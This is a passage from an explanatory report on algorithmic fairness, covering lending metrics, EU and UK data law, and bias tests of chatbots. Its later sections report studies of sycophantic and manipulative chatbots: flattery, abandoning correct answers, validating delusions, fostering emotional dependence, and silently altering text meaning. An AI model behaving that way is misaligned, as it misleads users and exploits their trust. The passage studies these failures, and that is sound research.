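X stands for everything the bank knows about her apart from her group. Ŷ(b) is the decision she would have received had she belonged to group b. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, describe the test as changing one attribute and assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. The formal definition also requires changing anything that the attribute influences. If a woman works part-time because of how her family divides its chores, the counterfactual man may work full-time, and the model has to treat the two alike. The bank therefore needs a theory of what sex causes to apply the test, but it cannot fully check that theory because nobody observes the same applicant as both a woman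 and a man.

### One model and two groups

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and that 800 in group a and 600 in group b would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would default | 40 | 80 |
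| Total approved | 760 | 620 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| Share of rejected applicants who would have repaid | 33.3% | 15.8% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly. It breaks demographic parity, because it approves 76% of group a and 62% of group b. It also breaks predictive parity, because approved applicants from group b default more often.

Either group could complain. People in group b get fewer loans. But a third of the people in group a whom the bank turned away would have repaid, about twice the share in group b (last row of the table).

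The bank could reach demographic parity by approving 760 people in group b as well. Only 600 of them would repay, so even if the bank predicted repayment perfectly, it would have to lend to 160 people who would default. That is 40% of those in the group who would default, compared with 20% in group a, and these borrowers would not benefit from loans they could not repay.

If the bank prefers predictive parity, it can keep approving the 540 good borrowers in group b and cut the number of bad ones it approves from 80 to 30. In both groups, 94.7% of approved applicants would then repay. But applicants who would default would have a 20% chance of approval in group a and only a 7.5% chance in group b.

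### Why the criteria conflict

The trouble is not specific to the numbers in the example. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who studied scores that predict reoffending, published an identity that links the quantities in the example. For each group, p is the repayment rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Out of N applicants, the model approves N × p × TPR who would repay and N × (1 − p) × FPR who would not. The ratio of bad approvals to good ones is therefore (1 − p) × FPR divided by p × TPR. By the definition of PPV, the same ratio is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

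FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the only term on the right that differs is p / (1 − p), which is 4 in group a and 1.5 in group b. The false positive rates must differ in the same proportion, as 20% and 7.5% do. So when repayment rates are unequal, a bank generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity.

The conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate, because p / (1 − p) is then the same for both. It also disappears if the model predicts perfectly, or if the bank simply never approves a bad borrower. In the latter case, the PPV is 100% and the FPR is zero in both groups, even if the bank turns away half of the good borrowers in each.

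Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds because, when both groups have the same error rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in repayment rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. A perfect model would widen the difference to 20 points, approving 800 people in group a and 600 in group b. Unless repayment rates are equal, both criteria can hold only if the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which makes it useless to a bank. Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together. The bank could approve 600 people in each group, of whom 570 in each would repay, but it would then be accepting 95% of the good borrowers in group b and only 71% of those in group a.

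Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of people who would repay is the same in both groups, and the average score of people who would default is also the same in both groups. They showed that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

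The same example gives a short version of the argument. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the repayment rate, p. If good borrowers score m₁ on average and bad borrowers m₀, then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) × m₀. So m₀ must equal 4 × (1 − m₁) for group a and 1.5 × (1 − m₁) for group b. Both groups can have the same two averages only if m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1, which means that every good borrower scores 1 and every bad borrower scores 0.

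### What the theorems leave open

These results, often called impossibility theorems, show that certain equalities cannot all hold at once, not that fairness itself is impossible. They apply to any set of yes-or-no decisions or probability estimates, so a bank would face the same constraint if it replaced its model with human loan officers.

The theorems also do not show that the conflict is large. If 78% of group b repaid instead of 60%, the same model would approve 74.6% of the group, and 94.1% of those approved would repay. The figures for group a are 76% and 94.7%, and few regulators would open a case over such small gaps.

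Where the gap is large, which criterion the bank should give up depends on which mistakes do the most damage and who suffers from them, and this cannot be settled by mathematics. Someone who thinks wrongful refusal is the main injustice has reason to insist on equality of opportunity. If the greater danger is lending to people who will end up in debt, the false positive rate matters more.

The theorems also take the base rates as given, which is probably their most important limitation. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, point out that models meant to predict crime learn from arrests, which vary by neighbourhood and race for reasons other than crime. Repayment is a better measure, but it depends partly on the bank. The ICO warns that a system limited to approving or declining may overlook the terms of the loan. If the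 bank charges group b higher interest, that may cause some of the group's defaults, in which case the bank would be partly responsible for the 60% in the example.

A model can also perform equally well for two groups while performing badly for both. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example with artificial data in which a model trained to minimise average error is right for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. A model trained to do as well as possible for the worst-off group is right for 83% and 82%. The minority gains a lot, but a bank could also close the gap by making the model worse for the majority without improving it for the minority. A good test should therefore report the accuracy for each group as well as the difference between them.

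Sometimes there is no trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment. As the ICO notes, if a model makes more mistakes about a minority because the bank has too little data on it, collecting more can reduce errors overall and even out the rates of correct predictions. However, the bank then holds more information about people in that minority.

### Can a metric fill the gap in an impact assessment?

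The data protection impact assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires is a natural place to test for fairness. Kasirzadeh and Clifford read regulators' guidance on these assessments and found that it rarely mentioned fairness. There was no reference to it in the EU regulators' joint guidelines, the general guidance from the French and Irish authorities, or the ICO's template. They call the omission of a core legal principle bizarre and identify three places in Article 35 where fairness should matter: the judgement of what counts as high risk, the provision on automated decisions, and the assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

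They then ask whether statistical criteria could supply the missing content. Their main worry is that there are many criteria, and if any of them will do, a controller has great freedom to call its processing fair. The bank in the lending example could truthfully report identical error rates across groups without mentioning the 14-point gap in approvals.

A regulator could reduce that freedom by requiring controllers to choose a criterion before testing, give reasons for the choice, and publish the figures for the other criteria. The ICO already calls it good practice for an organisation to document which approach it has chosen and why. Kasirzadeh and Clifford's other objection is harder to answer. The criteria address bias between groups, but discrimination is only one way processing can be unfair under the GDPR.

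They conclude that metrics belong in impact assessments but are unlikely to address every concern about automated decisions. They also suggest that carrying out the assessment thoroughly will often be a large part of acting fairly. That is practical advice for a company that cannot predict how a court will rule. But a bank can write an excellent assessment of a lending policy and still lend unfairly, as their own view that fairness involves weighing outcomes implies.

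### Legal words in technical papers

Much of the vocabulary of statistical fairness comes from American anti-discrimination law. Xiang and Raji argue in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) that researchers often misunderstand these terms, mainly "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Technical papers tend to use "disparate treatment" to mean that a model uses a protected characteristic such as race as an input, and "disparate impact" to mean that outcomes differ between groups.

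In a disparate treatment case, a US court mainly asks whether someone acted with discriminatory intent. Xiang and Raji doubt that this concept applies to an algorithm, since only people have intentions. In a disparate impact case, showing unequal outcomes is just the first step. The defendant can then justify them, and the claimant can respond that a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need. A formula that compares approval rates covers only the first step.

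US law on race and sex also protects white people and men, although researchers tend to write as if the law protected only minorities. In several landmark cases the claimant was a white man. Group a in the lending example might therefore sue if the bank lowered its threshold for group b alone.

Xiang and Raji illustrate the danger with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no black candidate would have been promoted. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. Some computer scientists and lawyers concluded that correcting an algorithm after seeing its results might be illegal. Others read the case more narrowly because the firefighters, unlike loan applicants, had spent time and money preparing for the test. On either reading, an engineer who corrects a model's statistical bias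 by treating groups differently may create a legal problem.

In employment cases, US regulators use the 80% rule, which Kirat and colleagues trace to California in 1972. Under this rule, hiring one group at less than four-fifths of another group's rate indicates discrimination. If a company hires half of its male applicants and a fifth of its female applicants, the ratio is 40%, which is below the threshold. The rule does not govern loans, but the lending example would narrowly pass it, since 62 divided by 76 is about 82%. A model can therefore fail demographic parity and still satisfy the best-known legal rule of thumb based on it.

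According to Kirat and colleagues, claimants can establish an initial case more easily in Europe than in the United States because they need not identify the exact rule or practice that caused the disadvantage. European judges have also dealt extensively with equal pay and part-time work, where American disparate impact law has done little. A metric designed for US hiring cases may therefore not suit the procedure or the typical dispute in an EU court.

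### Conditional demographic disparity and EU equality law

The closest match between a metric and European law comes from legal scholars. EU equality law distinguishes direct discrimination, such as refusing to hire someone because she is a woman, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Courts rarely accept a justification for direct discrimination, but they may accept one for indirect discrimination if the rule pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

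Demographic parity picks up the disadvantage but cannot separate the justified part from the rest. Conditional demographic disparity tries to do so by comparing people who share some characteristic R that might explain the difference. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues state the condition for fairness like this, with b as the disadvantaged group:

P(G = b | Ŷ = 1, R = r) = P(G = b | Ŷ = 0, R = r)

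Among people with the same value of R, group b should make up the same share of those approved as of those rejected. Suppose group a has 700 applicants with low debts and 300 with high debts, while group b has 350 and 650. If the model approves 88% of low-debt applicants and 48% of high-debt applicants in both groups, it approves 760 people from group a and 620 from group b, as in the lending example. Overall, group b receives 45% of the approvals and 61% of the rejections. Within each level of debt, its share of approvals equals its share of rejections, so debt accounts for the whole gap.

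Whether debt also excuses the gap is a legal question. A court might accept that a lender needs to consider applicants' existing debts, but it might be less willing to excuse the gap if group b owed more because lenders had overcharged it for years. Every characteristic that the bank adds to R changes the remaining disparity, often reducing it, so a bank that chose R itself could explain away almost any disparity. Wachter and co-authors, who proposed the measure, therefore want courts to choose the explanatory characteristics case by case, as Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues report.

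In another paper, Wachter and co-authors divide metrics into two families. "Bias-preserving" metrics, which include equalised odds, match a model's error rates to outcomes in the historical data. "Bias-transforming" metrics, which include demographic parity, compare the decisions themselves and do not treat the past as a neutral starting point. Wachter and co-authors prefer bias-transforming metrics because EU equality law aims for substantive equality, which means correcting inherited disadvantages as well as applying the same rules to everyone. But demographic parity has its own legal risk, since critics object that enforcing it can lead to reverse discrimination.

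Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tried the approach on three datasets: American criminal defendants, incomes in the US census, and applications to US law schools. They trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint and measured the results with both metrics, using prior convictions, education and grades as the explanatory characteristics R. The constraint performed differently on each dataset, and they conclude that AI-assisted decisions can be fair in law, depending on the case and the justification. The experiment cannot show that any of these models would withstand a legal challenge, because, as they acknowledge, they chose R arbitrarily, without legal or subject experts.

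Even a perfect match with equality law would deal with only one of the four defects in the EDPB's definition of unfair processing.

### The ICO's reasons for caution

The ICO recommends statistical tests but tells organisations not to rely on them as proof. The tests can reveal a discriminatory effect, but they are unlikely to show how it arose or which remedy would work. The bank's lower scores for women might come from too little data, records that reflect prejudice or the choice of input variables, any of which could produce the same gap.

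A statistical test of fairness also covers only what someone has chosen to measure. In one of the ICO's examples, an organisation checks whether its system has shortlisted a disproportionate number of women for a job. This check doesn't cover the terms of employment or whether the candidates are suitable. The ICO adds that unequal shares can be right, as when an aid programme gives more to those who need it most.

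Most tests compare one characteristic at a time, which can hide discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from black women, black men, white women and white men. It approves 80% of the white women and black men, and 60% of the black women and white men. Men and women then have the same approval rate, 70%, and so do black and white applicants. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues point out that demographic parity can compare any groups, including black women with everyone else, so the ICO slightly overstates the problem when it treats it as a weakness of fairness metrics in general. In practice, though, the groups get smaller with each added characteristic, and the estimates get less reliable.

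The ICO gives the example of a private company that uses facial recognition to scan thousands of people a day in a public place, without proper safeguards or an impact assessment. The system is equally accurate for every group. The ICO says equal accuracy does not make the processing lawful or fair, because data protection law also covers whether an organisation should be processing the data in the first place. Comparing error rates between groups could not reveal this problem, because it affects every group equally.

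The ICO also warns that some techniques for reducing bias may conflict with UK equality law. It advises organisations to keep testing a system after launch and to set limits beyond which they will stop using it. A model's decisions also shape the data for the next model. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

A bank cannot compare approval rates for two ethnic groups unless it knows, or guesses, who belongs to which. If it leaves ethnicity out of the data, its model can still use proxies for ethnicity, and the bank will not notice. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, calls this a dilemma, because developers have to test for discrimination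 on grounds they may not normally collect data about.

The problem does not affect every test. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can check its scores for gender bias without an Article 9 exception, although it still needs a lawful basis.

The UK has no exception specifically for bias testing, and the ICO tells organisations to find one that fits. In its main example, an employer uses software to score CVs and asks a sample of applicants about their beliefs to check whether certain occupations or qualifications act as proxies for religion. The employer can rely on the exception for substantial public interest together with a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 on monitoring equality of opportunity. A university researcher who labels faces by ethnicity to test a recognition system would use the research exception instead.

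The equality condition covers monitoring but not decisions about a particular person. An employer may conclude that its model would treat disabled applicants more fairly if it used information about their disabilities, and the ICO accepts that this can be true. But to use that information in significant decisions about those applicants, the employer needs their explicit consent or another public interest condition.

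Ruohonen argues that relying on consent fails in recruitment. Regulators doubt that a job applicant can freely refuse a possible employer. A loan applicant might feel similar pressure if she thought her answer could affect the decision.

### Article 10 of the AI Act and its replacement

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for bias and to correct any they find. Credit scoring and recruitment are on the high-risk list. In its original form, Article 10(5) let these providers process special category data to find and correct bias, under six conditions.

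The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and put a broader rule in a new Article 4a. The old rule covered only providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 4a also covers deployers, who use a system, so a bank that buys its credit model from a supplier can now rely on it. The new rule also extends to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The proposed changes to the GDPR's definition of personal data are separate and still under negotiation.

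The regulation's recitals give two reasons for the change. Bias can also come from how deployers use a system, and tools outside the high-risk category can keep people from public services. The recitals describe correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the corresponding exception in the GDPR.

Under Article 4a, as the European Union enacted it, an organisation may still use special category data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, limit reuse and apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation. No other party may receive or access the data. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed them.

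How strictly to limit such processing was in dispute. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended that it remain limited to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The political agreement on the regulation later reinstated the strict necessity standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

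| | UK, according to the ICO | EU, under Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a rule specifically for bias testing? | No, the organisation must fit its test into a general exception | Yes |
| How necessary must the data be? | It depends on the exception | Strictly necessary, and no other data would work |
| May outsiders see the data? | General data protection rules apply | No |
| When must the organisation delete the data? | General data protection rules apply | When it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends |

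The EU rule gives more certainty about whether testing is allowed, while the UK approach gives more freedom in how to do it. The ban on outside access could be a serious obstacle. Xiang and Raji want demographic data to be available for external audits, whereas Ruohonen concludes that a developer who sent such data to specialist researchers abroad would breach the AI Act. Ruohonen was writing about the old paragraph, but the new one contains the same condition. Deletion also causes trouble because, as Ruohonen notes, many companies retrain their models after launch, and bias they have removed may come back when they no longer have the data to detect it.

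Article 4a permits but does not require testing outside the high-risk category. For high-risk systems, the amendments postponed the duty to look for bias from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, providers should be able to rely on Article 4a before those dates to prepare.

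### The draft European standard on bias

Article 10 does not specify how much bias is acceptable or which metric to use. Some of that detail may come from prEN 18283, a draft standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Once the EU has officially recognised a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

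The standard is still in development, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, a newsletter item from 2026. The German standards body, DIN, lists an English draft dated November 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and in the middle of that month it still classed the work as a project. The last steps could be quick. An AI standard can skip its final vote if national members approve it at the earlier enquiry stage, under a temporary procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry stage would then have to wait for the next version.

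According to DIN's abstract, the draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of algorithms. This includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which is judged by what the companies intended their system to do. Legal fairness starts from what the data subject could reasonably expect and how the processing affects her, so a bank could meet its own specification and still have to justify the result to a data protection authority.

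## What tests of chatbot outputs find

Most statistical fairness criteria compare a model's decisions with actual outcomes, but ordinary conversation has neither. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) argues this for calibration, since a generated text has no true outcome against which to check a score. For the same reason, equalised odds and predictive parity cannot be applied. Demographic parity needs only decisions, but if a chatbot helps people with cover letters, someone would first have to define which letters count as favourable.

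A chatbot can still treat groups differently when it answers in free text. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) look for bias in a reply's tone, hedging, level of detail and attitude to risk. For example, two people who ask about the same investment might get the same facts, but one might get firmer warnings. Paul and Nandy keep the request fixed, change a demographic detail, and compare the replies on eight measurable features. Most bias tests of chatbots use some version of this comparison.

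### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) think the problem goes beyond missing outcomes. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, they argue that each of the usual fairness criteria either makes no sense for a large language model (LLM) or cannot be met in practice.

Withholding the sensitive characteristic is the simplest approach, but it is hard with an LLM because the ordinary text it learns from is full of such information. Removing that information can also change what a text conveys. In one example, a sentence says that Alice has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal, which hints that she went to Brazil. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint. LLMs can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from posts that never mention them.

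Testing a model against group fairness criteria requires a specific population. A lender can test its model on the people who apply for loans, but an LLM has users everywhere, who use it for different tasks. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no useful model can perform fairly on every population it might be used on. Which characteristics are relevant also depends on the task. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing this information for lending makes the model worse for medicine.

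Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity, and no single measure would suit poems, contracts and diagnoses. Counterfactual fairness would require a separate causal theory for every task an LLM performs. Two models that are each fair can be unfair in combination, and chatbot products often combine several models.

The paper's title overstates its argument. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, so their result differs in kind from Chouldechova's identity. They give good reasons to distrust any company that calls its model fair in general, but a model can still pass or fail a test for one use. For instance, all the criteria for lending also apply when an employer uses a chatbot to sort job applications. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests tied to particular uses and want companies to share data on what real users ask.

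### Changing only the user's name

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1.1 million requests that paying users had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2023 and the first days of 2024. The researchers had six OpenAI models answer requests as if the user had a different first name. They used 30 names to compare men with women, and 320 to compare racial groups as well. ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory feature or from a profile the user writes, and at the time it had the name in about 15% of chats.

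The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4o, pairs of replies without telling it which reply went to which name. They asked it whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Chance complicates this, because a chatbot can give the same person different answers to the same question. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. If its answers to a woman's name and a man's name are paired at random, in a quarter of pairs the woman gets education projects and the man gets engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse happens. Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the second share from the first, so a chatbot that ignores names scores zero.

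On a random sample of chats, every model's rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Rates were highest in story writing, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on all 66 tasks. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of replies. For GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the user's name came from memory as when it came from a profile.

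People mostly agreed with GPT-4o's judgements about gender. On a sample of 50 pairs, the correlation between its ratings and the average human rating was 0.86. For comparisons of Hispanic-sounding and white-sounding names, the correlation was only 0.34, so the low figures for race are less reliable.

A rate below one in 1,000 is reassuring for any single user, but less so for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The test also covers only the first message of a conversation. It changes only the name, so it would miss a chatbot responding to any differences in how women and men write or what they ask about. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because the chats are private. OpenAI has continued to use the test, and its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, has a section on it.

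Eloundou and colleagues also found that bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards replies that score well. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The team, mostly at Meta, first trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that never refer to people, and then rewarded it for helpfulness. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender. As the replies became more helpful, they differed more between groups in their yes-or-no decisions, advice, tone and assumptions about the person's ability.

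Both results can be right, because OpenAI's models started with stereotypes that training could remove, whereas the Meta team's started with almost none. The scoring model that Demir and colleagues used gave the same reply a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. They tried four ways of correcting for this, all of which slowed the growth of bias without stopping it.

Demir and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's test for applying the same question about stereotypes to every task without first establishing whether the task calls for different answers, as some tasks do.

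### When equal treatment is the mistake

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier bias tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring group differences. But ignoring these differences can lead to wrong answers. For example, US law allows a synagogue hiring an executive director to limit its search to Reform Jews, so a chatbot would treat all groups alike but give bad legal advice if it told the synagogue that religion can play no part in hiring.

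One test uses 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. Four sets concern facts, such as US law or which religious groups faced persecution in a country. The other four concern values, such as whether a joke is more harmful when it is about Africans than about Europeans.

Wang and colleagues use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model gets right. A model could do well on it by always picking out a group, so contextual awareness counts how often the model is right to do so:

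contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated the same)

Guessing gives about one third on either score. Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest on two popular older tests, at 0.95 or more out of 1. On the new questions, these two rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias nearly always lowered its difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model might correctly say that women are overrepresented in an occupation, then withdraw the answer when told to be fair.

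In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the value questions with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can detect relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. So they first asked the models whether group membership mattered to the question, and then asked for the answer. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on the four sets. The middle column averages three follow-ups, two that ask for less bias and one that repeats the question.

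| Questions about | Asked once | Asked again | Asked in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The gains in the last column are less impressive than they look. In 97% of the affirmative action cases, GPT-5.6 Luna's answer to the first step was that group membership mattered, when the right figure was 50%. Its accuracy over both halves of the set fell from 60% to 52%, about what it would get by choosing at random whether to distinguish. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the right answer to the first step, accuracy rose to 86%. The model can apply a distinction when told that one is needed, but it is poor at judging when one is needed.

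The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which may understate what they can do in conversation. The correct answers to the value questions are also open to dispute, since someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of them the other way. Wang and colleagues invite users to leave out any set whose values they reject. Four of the eight sets are explicitly about the United States. The factual questions still show that a model can treat groups alike and give wrong answers.

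### How human ratings reward agreement

Tests for sycophancy also keep a request fixed and change one thing about the user, here what the user believes or hopes to hear. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of sycophancy in *Alignment Without Understanding*: going along with a user's factual claims, judgements or feelings. A sycophantic reply need not be false. The chatbot that called a plan to hand over one's savings "brave" made no factual claim that anyone could check.

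Du and colleagues attribute sycophancy to training and design, since a chatbot has no career to advance by flattery. The usual explanation involves three steps:

1. A company shows people two replies to the same message and asks which is better.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices by giving each reply a score.
3. It adjusts the chatbot, over many rounds, so that its replies get higher scores.

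Most reward models turn scores into predicted choices with the same formula. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose replies A and B are equally good, except that only A agrees with the user, and people choose A 55% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The difference is small, but the third step trains the chatbot to maximize its score, and a chatbot that always agrees scores higher than one that agrees 55% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the chatbot to agree consistently, unless something else in the training counteracts it.

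Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for each link in this chain in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They analysed 15,000 human comparisons of replies and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. They then had the preference model used to train Claude 2 score replies to users who held one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. It chose the correction much more often when the correction was longer and more helpful, but it still favoured the sycophantic reply in about 45% of cases on the hardest misconceptions.

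Training against that preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Some kinds were present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings cannot be the whole cause. The models are long out of date, but the mechanism is still relevant because companies still train on preferences. Demir and colleagues cite the study to help explain why such training can make replies depend on irrelevant facts about the user.

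### Changing only the user's opinion

Sharma and colleagues also tested five chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on an argument or a poem, sometimes adding that the user liked it or did not like it. The comments were more positive in the first case and more negative in the second. In another test, they asked a factual question and then said they doubted the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

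Sycophancy is easy to score on factual questions, but a changed answer is not always a fault. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions, and counted 58% of cases as sycophantic. The model corrected a wrong answer in 44% of all cases. It gave up a right answer in only 15%, but those are the cases that should worry a patient.

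Because questions of judgement have no answer key, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) removes from a conversation every sign of what the user wants to hear and gets a fresh reply. A grader then rates how much the original reply differs in substance from the fresh one. A parallel test removes signs of the user's identity and status instead, so one method can measure both sycophancy and bias. The grader must disregard tone and warmth, which keeps trivial differences out of the score but also excludes a reply that gives the same verdict with more flattery. Du and colleagues would count such a reply as sycophancy if it indulges the user's feelings.

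The two problems can also overlap. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions in conversations with vulnerable people, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than with men's. Some groups were small and the comparisons were exploratory, so the gap is not established and warrants further testing. The figure also does not show whether the women's beliefs were more often true.

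### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

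Some expert testers warned OpenAI before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the required pre-release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version on the basis of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat problems of this kind as grounds to stop a launch.

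This is the clearest case of the mechanism in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. But the explanation comes from the company that made the mistake, and OpenAI published neither measurements nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up reward, so it is uncertain how much user feedback contributed. OpenAI also said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. For a man whose chatbot remembers what he said about his sister, the fact that memory can make sycophancy worse matters more than its average effect.

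Newer models appear to do better on the tests that companies now run. In its system card for GPT-5, a 2025 report on the model's safety, OpenAI describes "significant advances" in reducing sycophancy. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts written to elicit them. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports a separate test with 500 prompts, which found about 30% less bias than in earlier models. That figure combines several measures, including whether a reply mirrors or amplifies the user's political stance, so that particular measure may have changed little.

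In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that all the models from both companies except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Some models at first resisted a simulated user's delusions but agreed with them after a few more messages, which a test that stops after one reply would have missed.

### Dark patterns in conversation

Manipulation is harder to test for than agreement, because it depends partly on what the influence does to a person's judgement. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, avoids the difficulty by looking for recognisable tactics, much as regulators do with deceptive design on websites. It has 660 prompts, 110 for each of six categories:

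- *Brand bias* means favouring the developer's own products.
- *User retention* means trying to create a friendship or emotional tie that keeps the user coming back.
- *Sycophancy* means reinforcing the user's beliefs uncritically.
- *Anthropomorphism* means suggesting that the chatbot has human feelings or experiences.
- *Harmful generation* means producing dangerous or misleading content.
- *Sneaking* means changing the meaning of a text when the user has asked only for a summary or a rewording.

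Kran and colleagues gave these prompts to 14 models from five companies and used three other models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of conversations contained a dark pattern, with rates for the models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least, at 13%. Llama 3 70B's replies encouraged a relationship with the user in 97% of the conversations designed to test for that.

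The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out the behaviour, so these rates do not mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. The behaviour counted is also not always manipulative. A chatbot that helps with something dangerous may be doing what the user asked, which is harmful but not manipulative, and a careless paraphrase can change a text's meaning without serving anybody's interest. The retention results come closest to what the EDPB means by exploiting people's needs or vulnerabilities. All 14 models are now several generations old.

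### Models that learn whom to manipulate

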